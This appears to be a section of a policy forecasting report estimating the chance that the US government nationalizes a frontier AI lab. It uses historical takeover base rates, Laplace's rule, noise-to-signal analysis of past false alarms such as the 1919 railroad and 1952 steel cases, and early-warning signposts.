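The count below groups takeovers with a common cause into one episode. It leaves out bailouts that gave the government little control, such as the 2001 airline loans. It also leaves out routine cases in which federal regulators take over a failed bank and sell it, and the 1934 transfer of gold to the Treasury, since gold isn't a business. The count also excludes Chrysler's 1980 rescue, which is a close call because the government gained approval rights over large asset sales and labor contracts. Hanna describes the rescue as verging on nationalization.

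| Cause | Years | What the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| War | 1917–18 | Railroads, telegraph, telephone, radio, arms makers, German subsidiaries |
| War | 1941–46 | Factories, coal mines, railroads, oil companies, foreign subsidiaries |
| War | 1950–52 | Railroads and steel mills |
| Financial failure | 1971 | Passenger rail, through Amtrak |
| Financial failure | 1976 | Bankrupt northeastern railroads, through Conrail |
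| Financial failure | 1984 | Continental Illinois, a large bank |
| Financial failure | 1989 | Insolvent savings and loan associations |
| Financial failure | 2008–09 | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, AIG, GMAC, General Motors, Chrysler |
| Other | 1939 | Tennessee Electric Power Company's generating plants |
| Other | 1948 | Railroads, during a labor dispute |
| Other | 2001 | Airport security |

That makes eleven episodes in 93 years: three in wartime, five after financial failures and three others. Some of the boundaries are debatable. For example, a stricter count would merge Amtrak and Conrail, because both resulted from the collapse of the Penn Central railroad. Declared emergencies don't help to separate war from peace, because the country was under one continuously from March 1933 until at least 1974, according to the US Senate's *A Brief History of Emergency Powers in the United States*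 (1974).

The wartime cases have the most in common with AI. In April 1917, President Wilson used a 1912 law to take over radio on the day the Senate ratified the declaration of war. Radio was a new technology that the Navy considered vital. The Navy acquired companies and patents, ran about 50 commercial stations and closed the rest. The railroads, by contrast, legally remained privately owned, and their owners accepted government control fairly calmly because they were compensated generously.

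Takeovers became almost routine during World War II. Hanna's table for those years has 64 entries, one of which covers 3,300 coal mines. Many takeovers followed strikes or an employer's refusal to obey the government's labor board. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) puts the number of seizures in labor disputes at more than four dozen, which is consistent with that table. Some were very short. In January 1944, for example, the government returned the railroads after 19 days.

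In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in June, noting that Congress had refused to authorize seizures as a way to settle labor disputes. Five of the six episodes since then have involved failing businesses, and none has come from a war. A forecaster could reasonably give the wartime cases less weight for that reason, though Congress could still authorize a takeover in a serious war, since the ruling restricts what a president can do without Congress.

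### From a count to a probability

To turn the count into a forecast, divide the number of episodes by the number of years, then use:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

The term exp(−rate × years) is the chance that no episode occurs in the period, if the risk is constant and one episode doesn't make another more likely. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. For all eleven episodes, the rate is 11 ÷ 93, or 0.118 a year. Over four years, that gives 1 − exp(−0.473), about 38%.

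| Cause | Episodes | Yearly rate | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 3 | 0.032 | 12% |
| Financial failure | 5 | 0.054 | 19% |
| Other | 3 | 0.032 | 12% |
| Any | 11 | 0.118 | 38% |

The separate chances add up to more than 38% because two kinds of episode could occur in the same four years.

The result depends heavily on what counts as one event. If each of the 64 wartime entries counted separately, those entries alone would imply a 94% chance of a takeover in any four years, including quiet ones. The formula fails there because the entries aren't independent, since nearly all of them came from one war. Counting episodes instead removes most of this clustering. Merging Amtrak and Conrail into one episode matters much less, lowering the result only from 38% to 35%.

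The starting probability also depends on whether anything from 2010 to 2026 counts as a shift in control. If nothing does, the rate falls to 11 in 110 years and the four-year chance falls to 33%. The strongest candidate is U.S. Steel, in which the government holds a golden share. According to the Cato Institute, Trump used the share within months, after the company announced a pause at one of its operations. Counting this case raises the chance to 35%. Most other recent deals involve small stakes, and Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out that the companies consented, unlike the owners of the steel mills seized in 1952.

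### From any industry to AI

The 38% is the chance of some takeover. To get the chance that the government takes over a frontier lab, the forecaster also has to estimate how often an episode would include one.

A crude method is to treat AI as one of 20 equally exposed sectors, since the standard US industrial classification has 20. The yearly rate falls to 0.0059, and the four-year chance to about 2%. This is probably too low, because governments have tended to take over businesses that a war effort depended on or whose failure would spread to others, rather than picking industries at random.

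It is better to estimate the share separately for each cause. Suppose a new wartime episode would have a 30% chance of including a frontier lab. Labs would be obvious candidates, as radio was, but the military might get what it needed through contracts. For financial failures, 5% seems high enough, because the government has mostly rescued banks, railroads and carmakers, and a lab's failure would have to threaten its lenders or suppliers to prompt a rescue. The assumed chance for other causes is 15%. The 2001 takeover of airport security followed a catastrophe that exposed lapses by private operators, and the theft of a dangerous model could produce a similar reaction.

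Multiplying each rate by its share and adding the results gives 0.017 a year, or about 7% over four years. The shares are judgments, so another forecaster should use their own. Doubling the wartime share to 60% raises the four-year probability to 10%.

Past takeovers may also be a poor guide to present policy. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the government's recent interventions are open-ended and outside any crisis, unlike the wartime seizures and emergency rescues of the past. If so, the "other" category should have a higher rate. Doubling that rate raises the estimate for AI from 7% to about 8%, so the objection matters less than the choice of shares.

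Recent political news should stay out of the starting probability. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, was warning his peers that momentum favored people who want to nationalize frontier labs. That may well be evidence, but a forecaster who raises the starting probability because of it and later treats the same political shift as a signpost counts it twice.

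### When there is no precedent

One workshop participant gave a low forecast because nationalization was absent from the historical data. None of the 35 innovations had started in a private lab and moved to a government lab for completion. The raw base rate would be 0 out of 35, which is unusable as a starting probability because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

The standard remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. After s occurrences in n cases, the chance of an occurrence in the next case is:

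P = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no occurrences in 35 cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/37, or about 2.7%, for the next case. The rule assumes that, before seeing any data, every frequency f between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The chance of 35 misses in a row is (1 − f)^35, so after those misses high frequencies are very improbable and low ones remain plausible. Averaging f, with each value weighted by that chance, gives 1/37.

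The result is close to the participants' 4% for nationalization and has the same narrow meaning. It also has no time limit, because it applies to the next comparable innovation, whenever that comes.

Laplace's rule can mislead badly when the evidence is a stretch of time instead of a set of cases. Suppose a new industry has gone one year without a takeover. Treating the year as a single case gives a 33% chance of a takeover next year, while treating it as twelve monthly cases gives 48%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction that doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides the time. If the event has never occurred, its probability is the length of the forecast period divided by the combined length of the record and the forecast period. OpenAI has existed for about eleven years without being nationalized, so the chance over the next four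 would be 4 ÷ 15, or 27%. That is implausibly high, because the formula uses only the company's age.

The assumption that all frequencies are equally likely is also doubtful for rare events. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that it makes a frequency between 0 and 0.0001 no likelier than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare edge cases. The problem is worst with few cases. After three misses, the rule still gives the next case a 20% chance of success. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors method, which Epoch AI explains in a guide, starts from Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster replace the first case's probability of one half with a more sensible one. If that were 2%, the chance after 35 misses would be 1 ÷ (50 + 35), or about 1.2%.

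Background knowledge can matter more than a count of past cases. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* describes how Laplace used the rule to estimate the odds of tomorrow's sunrise from 5,000 years of sunrises, and got about 1.8 million to one in favor. Anyone who knows why the sun rises should be far more confident. For AI labs, background knowledge could raise the probability of nationalization, because of their military importance, or lower it, because of the legal obstacles to seizing them.

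The rule also gives a probability of 2.7% to any outcome that none of the 35 cases had, so forty mutually exclusive outcomes of this kind would total more than 100%. When there are several possible outcomes, the denominator should be the number of cases plus the number of outcomes, instead of plus 2. The five government-led forms and private development make six outcomes, so nationalization gets 1/41, or 2.4%.

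### Blending the classes

These estimates can be combined only if they describe the same event over the same period. Here, the event is that at least one frontier lab meets this reference's definition of nationalization within four years.

The outcomes in the workshop's forecast that best fit that end state are government lab, nationalization and legal compulsion, with a combined probability of 11%. Spreading that probability evenly over the roughly ten years to the end of 2035 gives a yearly rate of 0.0117 and a four-year chance of about 5%. If every consortium were also compulsory, the total would be 25% and the four-year chance 11%. These four-year estimates are rough because the forecast assumes that AIR-10 arrives by 2035, which probably pushes them up, and ignores takeovers after AIR-10 arrives, which pushes them down.

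The 59% from the historical tool covers every form of government-led project, but only three forms count here. Those three received 11 of the 34 points in the participants' forecasts. Applying the same proportion to 59% gives 19% over ten years, or 8% over four.

| Estimate | Four-year chance | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop forecast | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Technology classes | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |
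| US takeovers, share estimated by cause | 7% | 30% | 2.1% |
| US takeovers, equal sectors | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Blend | | 100% | 5.9% |

The workshop gets the most weight because its participants considered AI directly as well as the history. The technology classes get less, partly because the workshop's forecast already reflects them. The rule of succession gets no weight because its 2.7% estimate has no time limit, but it is a useful check that a low figure isn't absurd. Other weights would be defensible, but whatever the choice, a forecaster should write the weights down before looking at the result.

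The workshop's 23% figure for consortiums and private contractors converts to about 10% over four years. This also gives a rough minimum for partnership, because the IAPS test is stricter than the definition of partnership used here. The remaining probability goes to arm's length.

For nationalization, the starting probability is therefore about 6% over four years, with a plausible range of 2% to 11%. Over the three years of the question drafted in the previous section, 6% becomes about 4.5%. The small group of Manifold traders put hard nationalization before 2030 at 47%, far above this range. To move from 6% to 47%, a forecaster would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 14.

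## Counting false alarms in earlier strategic industries

The eleven takeovers counted above give a rough idea of how often the US government takes over private businesses, but they can't show how reliable the warning signs are. A list of takeovers leaves out false alarms, cases in which the warning signs appeared and the predicted outcome didn't follow. Suppose a member of Congress or a senior official had proposed each of the eleven takeovers beforehand, and politicians had also made a hundred similar proposals that didn't lead to takeovers. About nine in ten proposals would then have been false alarms, but a forecaster who looked only at the eleven takeovers would think a proposal was a strong sign.

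### Sorting signals and outcomes

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to predict currency crises, in which a country's currency collapses or its central bank runs down its reserves. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed watching several monthly indicators, such as exports and the exchange rate. They treat an indicator crossing a set threshold as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Each month then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the indicator gave a signal and whether a crisis followed within 24 months.

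| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A: correct warning | B: false alarm |
| **No signal** | C: missed crisis | D: correct silence |

For AI labs, the event to forecast is a takeover instead of a crisis. A history of completed takeovers provides cases only for cells A and C, so a forecaster needs other sources for B and D, which cover cases without a takeover.

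The four cells give a measure called the noise-to-signal ratio, which Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, writes as:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

The first bracket is the share of quiet months with a false alarm, and the second is the share of pre-crisis months with a correct warning. A ratio of 1 or more means that the signal is at least as common when no crisis is coming as when one is, so it is useless as a warning. The noise-to-signal ratio is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio, so a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4.

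*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) found that figure for the real exchange rate, the best indicator in its data from 23 countries. Stock prices scored 1.59, so the stock market signal was more common in quiet times than before a crisis.

For a harder test, Berg and Pattillo then set the thresholds using data up to April 1995, combined the indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis, and checked it against events up to the end of 1997, the year several Asian currencies collapsed. Of 460 monthly observations, 122 fell within the two years before a crisis. When any estimate above 25% counted as an alarm, the model produced 83 alarms, of which 31 were correct and 52 (63%) were false. It missed the other 91 pre-crisis observations.

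The alarms were still somewhat informative, since a crisis followed 37% of them, compared with 24% of the months without an alarm. Raising the threshold to 50% left only six alarms, five of them correct, but the model missed 117 of the 122 months that were followed by a crisis. Forecasters face the same trade-off with AI labs. Someone who waits for Congress to authorize a takeover before raising an alarm will have few false alarms but very little time to prepare.

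An indicator can have a good noise-to-signal ratio and still miss many crises. When Edison ranked the indicators for 28 countries, the real exchange rate came first on that ratio but fifteenth on the share of crises for which it gave any warning, because it signaled for long periods before some crises and never before many others.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 5% of strategic industries face a takeover within some period, that a certain sign appears in 90% of those cases, and that it also appears in 30% of the cases without a takeover. In 1,000 cases:

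| | Takeover | No takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 45 | 285 | 330 |
| **No sign** | 5 | 665 | 670 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 cases with the sign, 45 end in a takeover, so the sign's predictive value is about 14%. The sign is present in nine out of ten takeovers, but 86% of its alarms are false because cases without a takeover are so much more common.

Better information about false alarms would help the forecaster far more than better information about takeovers. Forecasters who study only the famous takeovers therefore miss the more useful evidence. If the sign appeared in all 50 takeovers instead of 45, its predictive value would rise only from 14% to 15%. If it appeared in 10% of the other cases instead of 30%, its predictive value would rise to 32%.

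### A rule for choosing the cases

A forecaster should decide which cases to count before looking up how they ended. Otherwise it is tempting to keep the proposals that came close to succeeding and dismiss the others as never serious. Under the rule used here, a US case counts if at least one of these things happened:

- a serving senior official proposed government ownership or operation of an industry, or said publicly that it might be necessary;
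- a member of Congress introduced a bill for it;
- the president ordered a seizure.

Senior officials include cabinet members, heads of agencies, senior White House staff and the chairs of the relevant congressional committees. Each dispute counts once, however many bills it produced. The outcome is whatever happened within three years, the period covered by the forecast question drafted earlier.

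There are three possible outcomes. A **takeover** means the government gained control of the businesses. **Weaker control** means it gained a new power over their ownership, management, prices or output without taking them over. Loans alone don't count as weaker control. **Nothing** covers everything else. Separating the last two preserves useful evidence that many studies would lose by combining them as failures to nationalize. For AI labs, weaker control could mean partnership or strict regulation, and someone preparing for either needs to know how often it follows talk of a takeover.

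Any list compiled without such a rule is skewed toward the cases people remember. Historians write about President Wilson's 1917 takeover of the railroads, but hardly anyone writes about a bill that died in committee. Edison raises a similar problem with research on currency crises, which usually includes only countries that have had at least one crisis. The bias can also favor failures, since a leaked memo makes a better story than a dull bill. The remedy is to pick a set of industries and years, search congressional records for every qualifying proposal, and count them all.

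The eight episodes below are well known, so they can show how the coding works but can't replace that search.

### The Plumb Plan, 1919

After the First World War, the rail unions wanted the government to keep the railroads it had run during the fighting. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the lines at a fair price and have a public corporation run them. The president, the workers and the managers would each choose five of its fifteen directors. Profits would pay off the government's bonds, lower rates and raise wages, according to the encyclopedia entry *Plumb Plan*.

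Representative Sims of Tennessee introduced the plan as a bill on August 2, 1919. A newspaper report from that day, *Propose Federal Ownership of Railroads*, noted that the four main rail unions and the American Federation of Labor had endorsed it. More than 99% of the railroad workers who voted in a ballot the previous December had wanted government control to continue. With officials already running the trains, a forecaster in August 1919 could easily have thought permanent nationalization was likely.

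There was also good evidence against it. Wilson had told Congress in December 1918 that the railroads had to go back to their owners. Under a law passed earlier that year, the government was to return them within 21 months of a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. Railroad executives were hostile to the Plumb Plan, and it had little support in either house of Congress.

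The bill failed. The Senate never ratified a peace treaty, so Congress had to pass another law to end federal control. That law returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920, seven months after Sims introduced his bill, and gave the federal regulator power to set minimum rates, oversee the railroads' finances and regulate mergers.

The outcome is therefore weaker control, though this depends on the starting point. The government had less power over the railroads than during the war but more than before it. The starting point here is the prewar period, because the law had always treated wartime operation as temporary.

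### The steel mills, 1952

Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the only one of the eight episodes in which the government took over existing businesses. In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their union disagreed over a new contract. Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board in December. The press speculated that he would seek a court order to delay a strike, and a seizure seemed unlikely.

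On April 4, the union announced that it would strike at 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. A forecaster who had waited for a firm sign would have had five days' warning at most.

The order, which the US Supreme Court attached to its opinion, kept the existing managers in place and allowed dividends to continue. The companies' presidents ran the mills on the government's behalf, but the secretary of commerce could now set pay and working conditions, which were the matters in dispute.

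The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. Two laws already allowed the president to take private property under certain conditions, but officials admitted that they had not met the conditions of either. The government described the procedure under one of them, the Defense Production Act, as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis ..." Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, but Congress took no action.

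Truman had seizure powers under the Defense Production Act but chose not to use them. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize an AI lab under that law today would have less authority than Truman had.

The steel case counts as a takeover because the government held the mills for nearly eight weeks, but a forecaster interested in lasting control would count it as a false alarm. The forecast question drafted earlier needs a rule for orders that a court later strikes down. A simple rule is to count any order the company obeys, whatever a court decides afterward.

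### Comsat, 1962

In 1962 Congress had to decide who would own the country's first commercial satellite network. The telephone company AT&T had paid for Telstar, a satellite that relayed live television across the Atlantic that July. But public money had paid for much of the rocket and space research behind it, and a group of liberal senators objected to giving a private monopoly the benefit. One of them, Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, introduced a bill early in the year to create a government-owned satellite authority.

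The Kennedy administration preferred a private corporation under federal supervision. Kefauver and his allies filibustered its bill until August 14, when the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end debate, the first such vote to succeed in 35 years. Kennedy signed the bill on August 31, about six months after Kefauver introduced his own.

The new company, Comsat, sold half its shares to communications companies and half to the public. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. That is weaker control, because the government gained formal board seats but far less than a majority.

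The satellite dispute has more in common with AI than the other two do. The technology was new, public research had helped to create it, the United States was competing with a rival power, and one large company was well ahead. The government got the satellite network it wanted without owning it. A forecaster who relied on the Senate fight would have overestimated the chance of public ownership. The president's support for a private company was better evidence.

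### Coding all eight episodes

The remaining five cases are simpler.

**Defense contractors.** In November 1969 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that the big defense contractors were really public firms and that the government should nationalize them. The contractors stayed private, but his article doesn't satisfy the rule because Galbraith, who had been an ambassador under Kennedy, no longer held office.

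**Oil and gas.** From 1973, during the oil shortages, Senator Adlai Stevenson III and others proposed a federal oil and gas company that would compete with private ones. Congress never created the company, but in December 1975 it extended price controls on domestic oil and set up a government oil reserve.

**Large banks.** On February 20, 2009, Christopher Dodd, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said that the government might have to take over some banks briefly. The White House replied that it wanted banks to stay private. A week later the Treasury announced a deal that would give it up to 36% of Citigroup's common stock. The Treasury sold the last of those shares in 2010. The same crisis led to takeovers of other companies, including General Motors, so coding this case requires naming the industry in advance.

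**5G.** In January 2018 Axios published a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official proposed that the government build and run a 5G mobile network, mainly to keep China out of it. The chair of the Federal Communications Commission opposed the idea the next day, and private companies built the networks. Officials later restricted the use of Chinese equipment, which arguably counts as weaker control. The outcome is coded as "nothing" because the restrictions gave the government no power over the phone companies' ownership, management, prices or output.

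**SpaceX.** In June 2025, during a public quarrel between President Trump and Elon Musk, Steve Bannon, a commentator who had formerly worked in the White House, urged Trump to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts but has not seized the company. The three-year period runs until June 2028.

| Episode | Sign | Fits the rule? | Outcome | Time to outcome |
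|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1919 | Bill | Yes | Weaker control | 7 months |
| Steel, 1952 | Seizure order | Yes | Takeover, struck down after 55 days | Same day |
| Satellites, 1962 | Bill | Yes | Weaker control | 6 months |
| Defense contractors, 1969 | Economist's article | No | Nothing | None |
| Oil and gas, 1970s | Bills | Yes | Weaker control | About 2 years |
| Large banks, 2009 | Committee chair's statement | Yes | Weaker control | 1 week |
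| 5G, 2018 | Leaked official memo | Yes | Nothing | None |
| SpaceX, 2025 | Commentator's call | No | Nothing so far | Still open |

A weaker form of control can follow a proposal without being caused by it. The oil shortages, for example, led to both Stevenson's bills and the price controls. A proposal can still help a forecaster, because a sign is useful if it appears more often before an outcome than otherwise.

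### The rate and its uncertainty

Six of the episodes satisfy the rule. One ended in a takeover (17%), four in weaker control (67%) and one in nothing (17%).

With so few cases, an interval is more useful than a single percentage. The standard exact method for proportions gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. For one takeover in six cases, the 95% interval is 0.4% to 64%. If only lasting takeovers count, the result is zero in six, and the interval is 0% to 46%. Even if the true rate were 46%, there would be about a 2.5% chance of seeing no lasting takeovers in six cases. Six cases are therefore too few to tell whether a bill leaves a 5% or a 40% chance of a takeover.

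The interval also accounts only for chance in a small sample, not for how the cases were selected, which is probably a larger problem. Most are famous disputes in which the government didn't take over, so the list is likely to show a low rate. If a qualifying sign also came before the ten other takeovers counted in the previous section, the rate would be 11 takeovers in 16 cases, or 69%. That is surely too high, because historians have recorded takeovers far more thoroughly than failed bills. If a full search raised the number of false alarms from five to 50, the rate would fall to 11 in 61, or 18%.

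So the same rule gives 17%, 69% or 18% depending on how thoroughly someone has searched for failures. Until that search is complete, forecasters should treat a bill or an official's proposal as fairly weak evidence of a takeover and avoid quoting any of these rates as established.

The noise-to-signal ratio needs even more care, because it also depends on how many quiet cases the forecaster counts. Following 20 sectors for 93 years, for example, gives 1,860 sector-years. If 11 of those sector-years had takeovers, all with a prior sign, and 50 of the others had false alarms, the ratio would be (50 ÷ 1,849) ÷ (11 ÷ 11), or about 0.03. That is far better than any of the currency indicators, but 82% of the alarms would still be false. The ratio looks good because most of the quiet cases are years in which nobody would have considered taking over, say, the restaurant industry. Counting only industries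 that officials plausibly regarded as strategic at the time is better.

The figure for weaker control looks more useful, though its interval is also wide, from 22% to 96%. Even without counting oil, where price controls already existed, weaker control followed in three of the six cases. In this small set, proposals for government ownership usually failed, but the government usually gained power. If AI follows the same pattern, a bill to nationalize a lab should raise the probability of partnership or stricter regulation as well as that of a takeover.

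Presidential support is a sensible sign to look for, but a forecaster should test it on cases that played no part in choosing it. Truman ordered the steel seizure himself, and no president backed public ownership in the other five cases, so requiring the president's support would remove every false alarm. But anyone with six cases and a free choice of signs can find one that fits perfectly. Berg and Pattillo warn about the same danger in currency research, where there are many possible indicators and relatively few crises.

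Some false alarms may have been real threats that companies defused. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments may respond to warning signs and so prevent the crisis, which makes a good indicator look bad. Companies can do the same. In September 1951, steelmakers who had been resisting demands to expand their plants for defense quickly gave in after officials summoned their chief executives to Washington and threatened more regulation. An AI lab might likewise accept government testing or share its models because it fears something worse. A forecaster who recorded only that no takeover followed would miss the effect of the threat.

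### Whether AI is different

False alarms in earlier industries may be a poor guide to AI because, as many people would object, AI differs from all of those industries. The objection is useful only if it identifies which number should change, since some of AI's peculiarities raise the numbers and others lower them.

Some differences between AI and earlier strategic industries make a takeover more likely. AI might help a stranger make a biological weapon or break into a bank, which steel mills and phone networks could not do. A few labs also do most of the AI work, so officials would have fewer companies to take over. Either difference is a reason to raise the 5% starting rate in the worked example.

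Other differences make a takeover less useful. When Truman seized the steel mills, the furnaces and workforce stayed, but a lab's most valuable people can resign and find other jobs within days. Steel executives also fought the government in court, whereas some AI executives have invited more government involvement. Officials who can get what they want through partnership have less reason to use force.

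AI may also produce more false alarms. Politicians and commentators discuss it constantly, and a member of Congress can introduce a bill to nationalize a lab just to attract attention. The more often such proposals are made without a takeover following, the weaker each new one is as evidence that a takeover is coming.

The table below returns to the illustrative sign, which appears in 90% of takeovers, and changes the other two numbers.

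| Chance of a takeover before the sign | How often the sign appears without a takeover | Chance of a takeover after the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 5% | 60% | 7% |
| 10% | 60% | 14% |

If AI doubles both numbers, the changes cancel out and the forecaster gets the same result as in the original example. The argument that AI is more dangerous and more important than steel supports a higher starting rate. Showing that a bill or memo is also stronger evidence of a takeover than it used to be would require evidence that such signs rarely appear unless a takeover is coming, and the current volume of talk about nationalizing AI suggests the opposite.

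A catastrophe would be the clearest reason to set the old false alarms aside. None of the eight episodes followed a deadly disaster that the public blamed on the companies' own products or services. The takeover of airport security did, and President Bush signed the law authorizing it within ten weeks of the September 11 attacks. If an AI model caused deaths on a similar scale, the failed bills of 1919 and 1962 would be a much poorer guide than they are now.

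## Choosing signposts that come early enough to matter

A weak sign that appears two years before a takeover can be more useful than a strong one that appears two days before. Counting a sign's false alarms helps a forecaster decide how much to adjust the probability when the sign appears. How much warning it gives depends on where it falls in the chain of events leading to government control.

### The chain from pressure to control

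A government takeover of a frontier lab would probably go through six steps. First, something puts officials under pressure, such as a new model that can hack into power stations. Senior officials then decide they want control. Third, they find or obtain the legal authority to take it. Fourth, they assign money and staff. Fifth, they take control through an order, a purchase or a transfer to a government lab. Finally, they consolidate control by appointing managers, moving researchers to a secure site or defending the order in court.

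| Step | Example of a sign | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A US agency finds that a Chinese model beats every American one at hacking | Leads by months or years |
| Intent | The president says that government should run a lab | Leads by days or years |
| Legal authority | Congress lets the president take control of AI companies in an emergency | Leads by weeks or years |
| Money and staff | A federal agency hires people to manage frontier training runs | Leads by weeks or months |
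| The act | An order gives officials control of a lab's training and releases | Coincides |
| Consolidation | Researchers move to a government site | Lags |

Governments can skip steps or take them out of order. Truman seized the steel mills without using the seizure powers that Congress had given him. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because of a reported way around its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, agencies, cloud companies and labs improvised the decision, and it was unclear who had authority over the release. A forecaster waiting for a new law would have missed the restriction.

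Whether an event is an early signpost depends on the outcome being forecast. A federal purchase of shares in a lab settles a question about federal stakes, but it could come years before a takeover. Under the question drafted earlier, a law that puts officials in charge of a lab's training and releases counts as nationalization, while a law that lets the president put them in charge in a future emergency is a leading indicator.

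### Which pressures give the most notice

The four triggers in the Cairo Review article (a capability threshold, loss of visibility, military dependence and a geopolitical shock) all belong at the start of the chain. Outsiders would notice some of them much earlier than others.

Military dependence builds slowly and shows up in contracts and budgets. A forecaster could track signs of it for years, such as secure facilities for selected models, which The Cairo Review predicts would come before any takeover. But the same evidence would also fit a lasting partnership.

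In a loss of visibility, officials find out too late about a training run or a jump in capability. They may then keep the discovery to themselves, so the public would learn last. One participant in the IAPS workshop thought such a surprise unlikely because the government would already know about progress inside the labs. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, were less confident. They found gaps in the government's ability to detect threats and recommended regular interviews with lab employees, inspectors stationed inside the labs, and plans with "red-lines" that would activate an emergency response. If officials published such a plan, forecasters could add its red-lines to their own lists of signposts.

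A capability jump or a rival's breakthrough could come suddenly. Five of the eleven participants in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* thought that legal compulsion would be more likely if an adversary had very advanced capabilities. This was the most common reason participants gave. They expected compulsion because it is a quick response, so this signpost might leave little time.

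The start of a large training run is probably a poor signpost. Some of the workshop's participants argued that officials may not recognize a model's importance until the run has finished. Officials might first recognize it during pre-release testing, which is confidential and lasts up to 30 days under the June order, so the public could have a few weeks' notice or none. Because officials may be slow to recognize a model's importance, a signpost should use a capability they are likely to notice. A model that finds serious flaws in banking software will probably get their attention sooner than one that speeds up a lab's own research.

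### How much warning three past cases gave

In August 1916, Congress passed an army funding law that let the president "take possession and assume control" of transport systems, including the railroads, in time of war. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and for the rest of the year railroad executives tried to coordinate traffic themselves while freight cars piled up near the eastern ports. On December 5, federal regulators told Congress that the lines had to operate as one system, under either their owners or the president. Wilson announced the takeover on December 26.

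**Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac**, private companies that owned or guaranteed about half of US mortgages, were taken over with much less warning. On July 13, 2008, as their share prices collapsed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers. He argued that if he had them, he might not need to use them. President Bush signed the law on July 30. On September 6, the companies' regulator put both into conservatorship, which gave it control of their management.

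The Intel deal shows how quickly the Trump administration can act, although it wasn't a takeover, since the government bought only about a tenth of the company. On August 7, 2025, Trump called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Fifteen days later, Trump announced the federal stake. According to CBS News, he said that he had suggested the stake to Tan and that Tan had agreed.

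| Case | Time from the newest law to the act | Another public sign | Time from that sign to the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | 16 months | US entry into the war | Nearly 9 months |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | 38 days | Treasury's request for powers | 55 days |
| Intel, 2025 | No new law | The president's attack on the chief executive | 15 days |

Among the signs in the table, legal authority came first only for the railroads. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the request for powers came first, as it usually must. Even the 38 days are open to dispute, because the regulator had been able to appoint a conservator since 1992. The most important thing the July 2008 law added was funding, by allowing the Treasury to buy the companies' shares and debt. A forecaster watching for funding would have been right to react to that law, even though the power to take control was already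 sixteen years old.

The money for the Intel stake came from earlier laws to support chipmaking, but Congress never voted on buying shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the administration had improvised its whole portfolio of stakes without legislation.

Legal authority is also a poor guide to timing in other cases. Wilson took over radio in 1917 under a law from 1912. A 1942 amendment to the Communications Act still lets a president take control of wire communications after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, but in the decades since, no president has used it to take over the phone network.

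A new power granted by Congress is more useful for estimating how fast the other steps could happen than for estimating how likely a takeover is. A president who already has the authority and the money can act within days of a shock. Passing a new law takes longer, and even after the September 11 attacks the law on airport security took about ten weeks. When Congress grants a new power, a forecaster should therefore shorten the expected lead times of the other signposts, whether or not the probability of a takeover has risen much.

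Three cases, all chosen because the government acted, are far too few for a reliable average, but they give a rough idea of how much warning to plan for. A charity that needs six months to move its safety research out of a private lab could have waited for a new law only in the railroad case, so it would usually have to start when the pressure became visible.

### What predicts oil nationalization

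Oil offers many more cases, because governments around the world have nationalized oil companies. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied cases from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

They explain this with a model in which a foreign-owned company can't commit to paying high taxes if the oil price rises, and the government can't commit to leaving the company alone. A state company would produce oil less efficiently, so nationalization wastes money. But when the price is high enough, owning the oil is worth more to the government than the taxes it can collect, even after that loss.

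Mahdavi (2014), in *Why Do Leaders Nationalize the Oil Industry?*, also found that high prices and undemocratic government made nationalization more likely. Nationalizations in his study came in waves. Leaders were more likely to nationalize after other countries had done so, which he attributes to a lower risk of retaliation.

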